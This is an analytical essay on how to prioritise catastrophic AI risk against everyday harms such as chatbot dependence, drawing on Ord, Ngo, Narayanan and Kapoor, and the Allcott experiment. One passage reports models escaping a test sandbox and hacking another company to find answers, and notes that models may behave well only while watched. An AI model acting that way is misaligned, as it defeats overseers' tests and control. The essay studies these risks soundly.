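Risk estimates are sometimes wrong by much more than a factor of ten. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers were assessing a machine that had already flown. Experts on AI catastrophe have less evidence to go on, and they disagree even more widely.

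Counting future generations makes the ranking far less sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. If the disaster also prevented 40 trillion years of future life, the same $100 million would save about 400 million years of life. Catastrophe work would still rank higher even if the disaster were a thousand times less likely.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Critics see that insensitivity as a fault, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed man asks for your wallet and threatens to torture a trillion people in another universe if you refuse. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his story, he can raise the number of victims until the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet.

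This objection seems to apply to Price's principle that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that opposed talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. As a very crude limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights. He also thinks people who dismiss the danger should carry the heavier burden of proof. Criminal courts place that burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would likewise be worse than wrongly worrying about one.

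He accepts that the mugging objection is reasonable in general, and says any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. He considers the objection irrelevant to AI because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. *Loss of control*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, also treats even a 1 per cent chance of extinction as worth taking very seriously.

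This is a good answer about the size of the risk, but a funder also needs to know how much a grant would reduce it, and that reduction can be tiny even when the risk is large. One chance in 100,000 is still far from a Pascal's mugging, since people sensibly wear seat belts against much longer odds on any single trip. However, the odds of a road accident come from counting past accidents, and the odds of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated that way. Price's principle is also about which risks to take seriously, so it doesn't settle which to tackle first. Price himself wants researchers to work on both kinds of risk and considers the quarrel between the two camps unnecessary.

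### No second chances

People usually make things safer by learning from failures. Ord argues that existential risks need "foresight rather than trial and error", because after an existential catastrophe nobody would be alive, or in control, to apply the lesson. 80,000 Hours calls losing control to much more capable AI a "one-way transition".

Ord illustrates how close such a moment can come with an event from October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American warship was dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine whose captain had lost radio contact and thought war might have begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, those two officers could have fired one, but this submarine happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to approve the launch.

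The argument that catastrophes allow no second attempt covers fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the United States alone, making it a catastrophe by the usual threshold, yet governments survived and could learn from it. They may not keep learning for long, because trial and error only really works while people can still feel the sting, as Ord says in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). That is a reason to prepare for rare disasters of every size, but only extinction and permanent loss of control rule out a second attempt.

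The work is also harder when researchers can't learn by trial and error. If no disaster has happened, they cannot check whether a precaution would have prevented one, and they may spend years on something useless. This objection is associated with the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the movement to prioritise the far future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one reply in an interview with Wiblin. He thinks AI safety used to be largely frustrating conceptual work but has become an engineering field, in which people can usually tell whether they have solved a problem.

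Small failures now provide some of that feedback. 80,000 Hours describes how OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment during an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. An engineer can fix the security hole and run the test again.

But 80,000 Hours also points out that models often seem to recognise when they are being tested, and that a more capable model could behave well until it no longer had to. Researchers can therefore learn quickly whether a safeguard works on today's models without knowing whether it will work on a more capable one. Safeguards against everyday harms are easier to check, because researchers can follow real users and see whether they improve. This is less helpful for addiction, which takes weeks of observation to detect.

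### How few people work on it

Ord came to see risks to humanity's future as "just as urgent" as present suffering, "yet even more neglected". The field has grown since he wrote that in 2020. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100, and 80,000 Hours now puts the number at a few thousand. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with between 3,000 and 4,000 employees.

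In the three-factor formula, growth from 300 people to about 3,000 makes catastrophe work a tenth as neglected as it was in 2022.

The comparison with a conservation charity also doesn't show that everyday AI harms get more attention than catastrophic risks. Bias and misinformation clearly do, since they have large research literatures, but addiction doesn't appear to. Even if Chalkidis and Søgaard's search missed most of the relevant papers, the few thousand people working on catastrophic risks would be a large field by comparison. The argument from neglect favours catastrophe work over everyday harms as a group, but it may favour work on dependence over both.

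80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a reason to expect the neglect to continue. AI companies want to make money quickly and would not suffer all the harm they risk causing, while politicians think about the next election. These incentives discourage work on preventing catastrophes, but they also discourage companies from making their chatbots less absorbing, at least where longer use brings in more money.

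### Whether visible harms correct themselves

The remaining argument is that society will handle everyday harms without much help. Someone who loses money to a faulty product can sue, switch to a rival or vote for stricter rules, so the company has a reason to act before any of this happens.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo developed this idea in a 2021 essay on the risks from narrow, non-agentic AI, systems that lack general abilities and do not act independently to pursue their own goals. He asked which dangers from these systems could damage humanity's long-term future, and described his answers as very speculative. The dangers he considered included permanent dictatorship, new weapons, failures of essential services, and the mistreatment of digital minds. He started from the expectations that technology's benefits usually outweigh its harms and that people usually stop uses that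 are bad for humanity, though he admitted that the second is less reliable.

Ngo took manipulation seriously. Developers can collect plenty of data on it because many people can give detailed feedback, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. Manipulating one person also depends little on the rest of the world, so the task suits a narrow system. A system that could not out-argue people might still be very good at exploiting their emotions.

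Ngo separated "mind-hacking" from "propaganda". In mind-hacking, somebody aims a powerful technique at a chosen target, as when an interest group uses AI to persuade or coerce a politician. He expected governments to ban the most direct forms quickly, partly because elites would be the most valuable targets. He thought protective tools would eventually be as common as spam filters, but wasn't sure they would work as well.

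Propaganda uses weaker techniques on whole populations. Ngo thought it would probably affect each person less but would be much harder to suppress, and that its audience would be less informed and less likely to protect itself. He thought its main danger was that it could stir up anger and polarisation, making a totalitarian takeover more likely.

Ngo was less worried about addiction. Many people avoid heroin because they know how addictive it is, and he expected similar knowledge to protect people from addictive AI, along with tools such as website blockers. He predicted a large public health problem but not a catastrophe. He left open whether it would be bad for AI friends and partners to replace human ones, but noted that AI companions would give manipulators new opportunities.

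The comparison with heroin is uncomfortable because heroin still ruins many lives despite strict laws and a terrible reputation. Ngo conceded that AI products would be easier to start using, and many pupils now use chatbots for their homework. The chatbots that people become attached to are also far more general than the systems he was writing about.

### Ngo's exchange with Christiano

Part of the essay was a reply to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who had described a catastrophe that unfolds slowly. He feared that AI would become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and that human reasoning about what people actually want would then gradually lose influence over the future.

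Ngo replied that AI could strengthen human reasoning too. For example, Google's search engine gives people much better access to information, even though the company tunes it mainly to easily measured targets. In the comments, he told Christiano that a long-term concern is plausible only if there are reasons to think the harms outweigh this help. Otherwise, someone could have raised the same concern centuries ago about machines stronger than human muscles.

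Christiano answered that he was talking about relative influence. If automated systems benefit from better reasoning as much as people do, people can become much better informed and still lose control over where society is heading. He thought muscle power was different because an engine can serve any long-term goal, while AI may be easier to apply to some goals than to others.

They also disagreed about whether anyone would notice in time. Ngo distinguished measurements easy enough to use in training from harder ones that show whether a system already in use is doing a good job. For a companion app, the easy measurement might be whether a user replies, and the harder one a year-long study of whether users still see their friends. Ngo thought a system trained only on the easy kind wouldn't learn to cheat on the harder kind, and he expected whole academic disciplines to study the most powerful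 systems. Christiano expected developers to train for good results on the harder measurements too, and thought that even these would fall short of what people really want.

Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument. He deleted the discussion from another version of the essay because Christiano said he had not meant narrow systems. Christiano thought his own story was probably unrealistic in several ways.

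Ngo's demand is reasonable for a claim that AI will ruin the long-term future, but people can reduce everyday harms without meeting it. A chatbot that helps most of its users may still need changing because it harms a few. However, self-correction requires somebody to pay for the expensive measurement and somebody else to act on the result.

### Slow corrections and early warnings

The response to smoking took decades. Researchers published strong evidence linking it to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General warned the public in 1964, but the largest cigarette companies did not settle with most American states until 1998. Smoking did fall, consistent with Ngo's argument, but in the meantime it killed far more than a million people, enough to pass the usual threshold for a catastrophe, although the deaths accumulated gradually. 80,000 Hours counts about 50 years between the first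 scientific warnings about climate change and the Paris Agreement.

A correction can also fail to prevent further problems. US regulators introduced new safeguards after the flash crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. But in August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

Courts and markets correct harms best when the injury appears quickly and the victim knows who caused it. Smokers' tumours took decades to appear, and tobacco companies disputed the cause. Dependence on a chatbot can also build up slowly, and manipulation may never be discovered. The argument that these systems will correct AI harms is therefore more convincing for obvious harms, such as a chatbot insulting its users, than for subtle ones, such as flattery.

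Society may do more to address catastrophic risks than the argument assumes. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, written soon after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, criticises stories of AI disaster in which humanity ignores the risk until it is too late. Governments had started to act while AI was still having little effect on the economy, and the essay predicts stricter rules as systems become more powerful. It recommends working on the quality of regulation instead of campaigning for regulation in general.

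Commenters on the essay objected that the declaration from Britain's AI summit was vague, that governments might pass sensible rules but leave a gap for openly released models, and that the trend could reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some commenters also credited much of the new policy to people who had spent years warning about AI, which makes it hard to say what governments would have done without them. The same difficulty applies to everyday harms, because a court cannot act on a death linked to a chatbot until a family sues.

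## Two views that reject the ranking

Some researchers think today's harms make a catastrophe more likely, or could add up to one, so anyone who reduces them is already working on catastrophic risk. They reject an assumption that people usually make when they argue over which risks to tackle first, that everyday harms and catastrophes are separate problems competing for the same money. Other writers think both sides of that argument exaggerate how unusual AI is, and expect it to bring the same troubles as any major technology. Some psychologists also doubt that researchers have shown chatbots to be addictive.

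### How present harms could feed a catastrophe

The belief that small harms contribute to large ones relies on the concept of an existential risk factor, from Ord's *The Precipice*. This is a situation that may not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could push governments to use nuclear weapons or invent something worse.

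Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that already documented effects of AI work in the same way. Their argument does not depend on a future system with human-level intelligence. For example, many American officials fear that China will overtake the United States in AI. Even if a Chinese lead would do no harm, the fear of one could start an arms race in which governments skip safety precautions and stop cooperating on other dangers.

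Technology companies have also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for the news they distribute, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. A government that struggles this much over news payments may find it even harder to impose expensive safety rules.

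Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call all this a hypothesis. They also say little about AI's benefits and do not try to estimate its net effect on existential risk. This is a large gap, because the same technology that strains relations between governments might also help them spot a new virus early.

The philosopher Adam Bales goes further and describes harms that could themselves amount to the catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

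1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents and falling wages.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose a cyberattack on a city's hospitals would do 10 units of harm by itself, and a wave of false rumours would also do 10. If the rumours send patients to the hospitals that the attack has closed, the two together might do 50. The catastrophe Bales describes does not require a rogue superintelligence, because he assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system tries to seize unlimited resources.

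He compares his method to NASA's analysis of how a space mission might fail. He wants to show only that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. He also accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of that work, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, and votes and purchases lose some of their influence even without a coup. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls risks that build up gradually "accumulative", and contrasts them with "decisive" ones such as an uncontrollable superintelligence.

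Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reach a similar position by arguing that a project belongs to the field of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked, yet often talk as though the field were about catastrophes caused by future systems. This makes work on bias, privacy and misinformation look marginal, which affects who gets funding and whom politicians ask for advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who work on these problems to collaborate much more closely with those who work on catastrophes, and want every effort to reduce harm to be judged on its merits.

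However, judging by merit still permits the ranking. A funder could accept the whole argument and spend everything on catastrophic risk, on the grounds that doing so prevents more harm per dollar. But the funder could no longer dismiss dependence on chatbots as outside its field.

### From a lonely user to a failed emergency response

Most of the harms on these lists already involve governments, large companies or armies. Dependence on a chatbot starts with one person in a bedroom, so it needs a longer chain to reach a catastrophe. One version goes like this:

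1. Many people come to rely on chatbots for company and for everyday decisions.
2. They see less of other people and get worse at working things out for themselves.
3. They come to trust their neighbours and public officials less.
4. When a dangerous new disease appears, too few of them follow good advice.
5. An outbreak that governments could have contained kills millions.

Some evidence supports the claim that relying on AI weakens people's skills and relationships. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found converging evidence that people who hand their thinking over to AI lose skills and perform worse when it is unavailable. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a review of research on AI companions, describes a Chinese survey of 496 people about the companion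 app Replika. In that survey, dependence partly accounted for the link between emotional exchanges with the chatbot and poorer communication with other people. Like most such surveys, it was done at a single point in time, so it can't show which of these came first.

The loss of trust is mostly conjecture. Someone who spends every evening with an AI companion may not have known the neighbours even before that. The later steps make sense in general, since quarantines and vaccination campaigns only work if enough people cooperate. But many other things affect cooperation, including party politics and the government's own mistakes. Chatbots might even help by giving accurate medical advice to people who ignore officials.

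The size of these effects matters a great deal in the example of the invented funder with $100 million. There, dependence caused the loss of 2 million years of healthy life, and there was a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 40 billion years. If that chance would be 0.99 per cent without dependence, then dependence also causes an expected loss of another 4 million years, twice the direct loss. The table compares what the funder achieves by removing a twentieth of the dependence with the 400,000 years that catastrophe work would save.

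| Percentage points that dependence adds to the chance of catastrophe | Indirect loss, in years of life | Years saved by dependence work | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | Catastrophe work |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 102,000 | Catastrophe work |
| 0.01 | 4,000,000 | 300,000 | Catastrophe work |
| 0.02 | 8,000,000 | 500,000 | Dependence work |

Nobody can measure a difference of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe. But the funder still has to choose, because a link between the two problems only changes the figures being compared.

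### Whether continuity proves too much

Critics can object that this reasoning would make almost any good cause count as catastrophe prevention. Divorce, debt and gambling also leave people isolated and distrustful, so marriage counselling would qualify too. A label that fits every good cause does not help anyone choose between them. The same reasoning could equally support the opposite conclusion, since an AI companion that helps a widower through a bad winter might leave him better able to help his neighbours in the next emergency.

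Supporters can reply that some risk factors are much stronger than others. A war between great powers matters more than the divorce rate, and neither Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument nor Bales's requires all harms to matter equally. This reply is fair, but it supports work on some everyday harms far more than others. Surveillance, concentrated power and disinformation directly affect the institutions that would have to handle a crisis. Dependence on chatbots affects those institutions only indirectly, through many weak causal links, so a better argument for more work on it is the harm it does to users.

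### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the picture of AI on which many fears of catastrophe depend. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects on society will arrive over decades as organisations slowly learn to use it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

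Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They put it in the same group as the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation probably won't reveal whether a war is coming.

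The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Until the measurements arrived, 2 per cent was the right figure to plan with, and the astronomers knew they had years to improve it, but nobody knows whether misalignment research will produce an answer before somebody builds a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that forecasters cannot produce an equivalent figure for AI, because they have neither similar events to count nor a precise model to calculate from. On this view, the probabilities in any comparison like the funder's are guesses, and governments should not base policy on them.

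Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of calculating priorities, but they still have some. They write that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". They think this focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. But they blame the harms on people and organisations pursuing their own interests, and they think the harms would be extremely serious, though not a threat to humanity's existence.

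They want governments to aim for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. Many of the measures they list would help whatever AI turns into:

- support for a free press and fair labour markets
- more technical expertise in government
- early-warning systems and compulsory reports of adverse events
- legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers

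Other measures on their list include releasing powerful models openly and encouraging competition. These would spread power more widely, which helps if the main danger is a few companies or governments having too much of it, but they could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor say this conflict cannot be avoided. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a handful of organisations, because that would concentrate power and because a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it. If they are right, work on everyday harms will sometimes conflict with work on catastrophe.

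Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that "normal" technologies can do harm for a long time, as the Industrial Revolution did through harsh working conditions and exploitation. They also contrast cars, whose failures people can usually trace to the manufacturer, with social media, where researchers still argue about the harm and regulators have been slow to act. Dependence on a chatbot looks more like social media, so calling AI normal gives no reason to expect the market to deal with that dependence.

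Some readers took the essay as a reason to relax. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that they should have said more clearly that resilience also matters for diffuse risks. They did not mean to make adapting to AI sound trivial. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

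*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This is correct, and it weakens the case for being calm about catastrophe much more than the case for resilience against everyday harms. For example, a system for psychiatrists to report patients whose delusions involve a chatbot would be useful whether AI turns out to be like electricity or entirely new.

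### Twelve studies of bonds with machines

Some sceptics question the harms themselves. In 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues published a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of what researchers had measured when they wrote about "attachment" or "addiction" to AI. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports their conclusion that people form bonds with robots and chatbots that matter to them, but that the 12 studies reviewed do not establish that these bonds are true attachments or a distinct addiction.

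Attachment has a strict meaning in psychology. An attached person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. A woman who enjoys chatting to Replika after work may do none of these things. Impram and colleagues also defined problematic use strictly, by signs much like those in Goodman's definition of addiction: lost control, neglect of other parts of life, or use that continues despite real harm. They treated physical robots separately from software, because researchers can learn little about a teenager's conversations with a language model by studying how a robotic animal comforts an elderly patient.

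The review covers only 12 studies, two of which had not been peer reviewed, and it is not exhaustive. The team no longer had the records of its original database search, so it rechecked every source, dropped two and added one it had overlooked. More importantly, a study that did not ask users whether they had lost control could not have detected that loss. The review is a good reason to stop treating chatbot addiction as an established fact, but it does not show that chatbot addiction is rare or imaginary.

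Other researchers interpret the evidence on attachment differently. In work described by Harvard's HBS AI Institute, Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right framework for AI companions because they engage the same psychological systems people use to give and receive care. According to a more cautious Neuroscience News report on a new scale for measuring attachment to AI, questions designed for human relationships may work for chatbots without showing that people are genuinely attached to them.

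### What researchers mean by addiction

The terminology is even less settled for addiction. Dagnino and colleagues found that researchers often used "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. One 2025 study said that dependence on AI was gaining recognition as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year said that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Most of the 37 studies surveyed participants only once, and 20 used college or university students.

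*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* proposes reserving even the word "dependence" for people who have lost some control over their use or whose lives have suffered. On that definition, a man who talks to a chatbot every night and would miss it badly is not dependent if he can stop when he needs to and his work and friendships are fine, though many surveys would count him as dependent.

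On the other side, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that chatbots belong in the framework of behavioural addiction. They are always available, respond quickly and personally, and are unlikely to reject users. These features make addiction more plausible, but pet dogs have most of them too, so the features alone can't show that it happens.

Users' own accounts are better evidence. Neuroscience News describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. These accounts come close to meeting Goodman's two criteria. The researchers chose the posts because the writers already suspected addiction, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the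 problem is, but it is strong evidence that some people have it.

### Earlier alarms

Sceptics can also point to a long record of similar fears about radio, films, comic books, television and video games. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate committee that comic books encouraged juvenile delinquency, and publishers responded with a code of self-censorship that lasted for decades. The scholar Carol Tilley later found from Wertham's papers that he had altered and exaggerated some of his evidence.

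Few people now think that radio serials ruined a generation, but the record of such warnings is mixed. Doctors were right about cigarettes, psychiatrists recognise gambling as an addiction, and the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases in 2019. People also tend to remember the alarms that look silly in hindsight, which makes the record seem more reassuring than it is. The record is a reason to ask for better evidence than Preston had, but it doesn't show whether chatbots are more like comics or slot machines.

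Researchers have not settled whether problematic AI use is a new phenomenon or the latest form of trouble with phones and the internet. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a study of social anxiety, takes a middle position. It argues that the motive is old, since people have long used technology to make up for something missing in their lives, but that it is new for one system to be a tool, a source of information and a conversation partner at once.

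### Benefits, and harm without a diagnosis

Companions also do some good, which an estimate of their harm has to subtract. In one of the 12 studies reviewed by Impram and colleagues, 90 per cent of the surveyed students who used Replika said they were lonely, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply research on close relationships and conclude that chatbots' responses can make people feel supported and connected. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) cite some evidence that loneliness eases and mood improves in the short term, but also reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

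The survey of students probably overstates Replika's benefits, because people who got nothing from it had little reason to keep using it. Feeling supported by a chatbot is also different from being less lonely a year later. Even so, a policy that removed AI companions would take something away from people who value them. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a more responsibly designed companion avoids this problem, because it counts only the harm the makers could have prevented.

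A harm can also be serious without being an addiction. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that people grieve when their companions are altered, as Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes the same reaction in a Norwegian study that interviewed 25 Replika users over time, and in a Spanish study of a Reddit forum with more than 70,000 members. After mass deletions of companions, people on the forum wrote of pain, helplessness and "losing a lifeline". Someone who grieves in this way may have used the app for only half an hour a day and never lost control of their use.

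The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* tries to distinguish bonds with AI that help people from those that hurt them. Its author proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases in which someone repeatedly cannot adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, and suffers lasting distress or disruption as a result. The author presents this as an idea to test and doesn't claim to have found a syndrome.

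The diagnosis makes no difference to the scale of the problem. A year of distress is just as bad if no diagnostic manual names it, and doctors who get worse at colonoscopies endanger their patients even if they aren't addicted. The diagnosis matters more for tractability. Better information and an occasional reminder may be enough if most heavy users can stop when they want to, but companies will have to change the product itself if many have tried to stop and failed.

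## How optimising for attention or approval can produce compulsive use

If many heavy users have tried to stop and failed, it matters whether the product made stopping hard. Any weakness that engagement optimisation creates or feeds could grow as AI improves, while one that users already had should stay roughly the same size. This is because a more capable system should be better at whatever its makers train it to do, including keeping people in a conversation.

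### How companies tune a feed and a chatbot

A social media feed works roughly like this:

1. When someone opens the app, software gathers hundreds or thousands of posts that it could show.
2. A statistical model, trained on what users did in the past, predicts how likely this person is to finish each post, like it or comment on it.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top.
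4. It records what the person does next, and engineers use those records to train the next version of the model.

Suppose a company ranks videos by score, giving 1 point when a viewer finishes a video and 10 when they comment. If 60 per cent of viewers finish a calm video and 1 per cent comment, it scores an average of 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.7. If 40 per cent finish an infuriating video and 8 per cent comment, it scores 0.4 + 0.8, or 1.2, so it ranks first without anyone at the company having to decide to infuriate viewers.

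Companies also use A/B tests to adjust the app around the feed, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeping the one that does better on some measure. If that measure is time spent, many small improvements can together make an app very hard to stop using. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), compares social media with gambling apps, which are also always available and continuously refined through A/B tests.

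A chatbot has no list of posts to rank, so most of the optimisation happens in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that can already predict text and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

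### When approval and benefit come apart

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply just after reading it. That is a good guide when the user can judge the reply at once, as when code fails to run, but a poor one when the harm doesn't appear until the next day.

Suppose a woman is writing a romance story with a chatbot at one in the morning and asks for another chapter. The chatbot can write it or suggest stopping until tomorrow. The figures are invented, and the points measure her wellbeing.

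| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up | Effect on her tonight | Effect on her tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes another chapter | 90% | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Suggests stopping | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on thumbs-ups favours the first reply, which leaves her 3 points worse off than the second. The company could correct this by subtracting a penalty for tiredness the next day, but it would first have to find out how she felt then. With a penalty of 0.1 per point of harm, the first reply would score 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, the same as the second, and any larger penalty would favour stopping.

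*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, makes the same point about real systems. Companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and have difficulty turning them into the frequent signals that training needs. Retention targets and usage-based pricing encourage the same behaviour as the ratings. The paper mentions a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. This case shows that such use can happen, but not that the training caused it.

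### Habit and temptation

The woman's tiredness might also make her want the chatbot's company more the next night. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) models this kind of repetition for social media. It treats addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the demand for it later, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

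Habit accumulates as a stock:

**sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)**

Here xₜ is how much someone uses the apps in period t, sₜ is the stock of habit left over from earlier use, and ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) is the share that carries over into the next period. A larger stock makes further use more attractive.

Temptation enters separately. Somebody planning ahead values the coming period's use at u(xₜ), but when the time comes chooses as though it were worth

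**u(xₜ) + γxₜ**

If γ is zero, people stick to their plans. The larger γ is, the further they exceed them. In the model, people may also underestimate their own γ and choose without paying attention to the habit they are building.

The two forces multiply each other. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes a day to someone's use, ρ is a half, and each minute in the stock adds half a minute of use. In the first period, the excess is 20 minutes. That leaves a stock of 10, which adds 5 minutes in the second period and brings the excess to 25. The excess rises to about 29 in the third period and settles at 40, twice what temptation alone would add.

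This idea of addiction is broader than Goodman's, which requires significant harm. Someone who regularly scrolls for ten minutes longer than planned has a self-control problem in the economists' sense, but few psychiatrists would call that person an addict.

### The experiment

To estimate the size of these effects, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. "Social media" in the results therefore includes some ordinary browsing. The economists then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

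The first treatment was designed to measure habit. A quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, their use was still 19 minutes a day lower than other participants' over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that.

The second treatment measured self-control. About 60 per cent of the participants got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, and the limits took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, and a person who always followed their own plans would have no reason to. Yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained them, and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

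Participants were only partly aware of the problem. Those who received neither treatment repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about six minutes a day on average, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

Allcott and colleagues fitted the model to these results and estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed only 22 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the habit that excess use builds up over a longer period than the experiment lasted, so they modelled that part instead of observing it directly. The estimate relies on simplifying assumptions, such as linear demand, but most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects.

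The effect also varied widely between people. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The benefits of cutting down were modest. Participants who earned the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The economists value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

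The participants were volunteers aged 18 or over, with an average age of 34. The study began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. Weighting the sample to better match the national population raised the estimated effect of self-control problems. But the surveys guided participants through setting their limits step by step, and a tool hidden in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

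A larger limitation is that the study by Allcott and colleagues does not show whether the apps' design caused the overuse. It measured how much people overused the apps as they were in 2020, and did not compare a ranked feed with an unranked one. Participants also said that they exercised and saved too little, and people put off exercise without anyone designing a product to make them do so.

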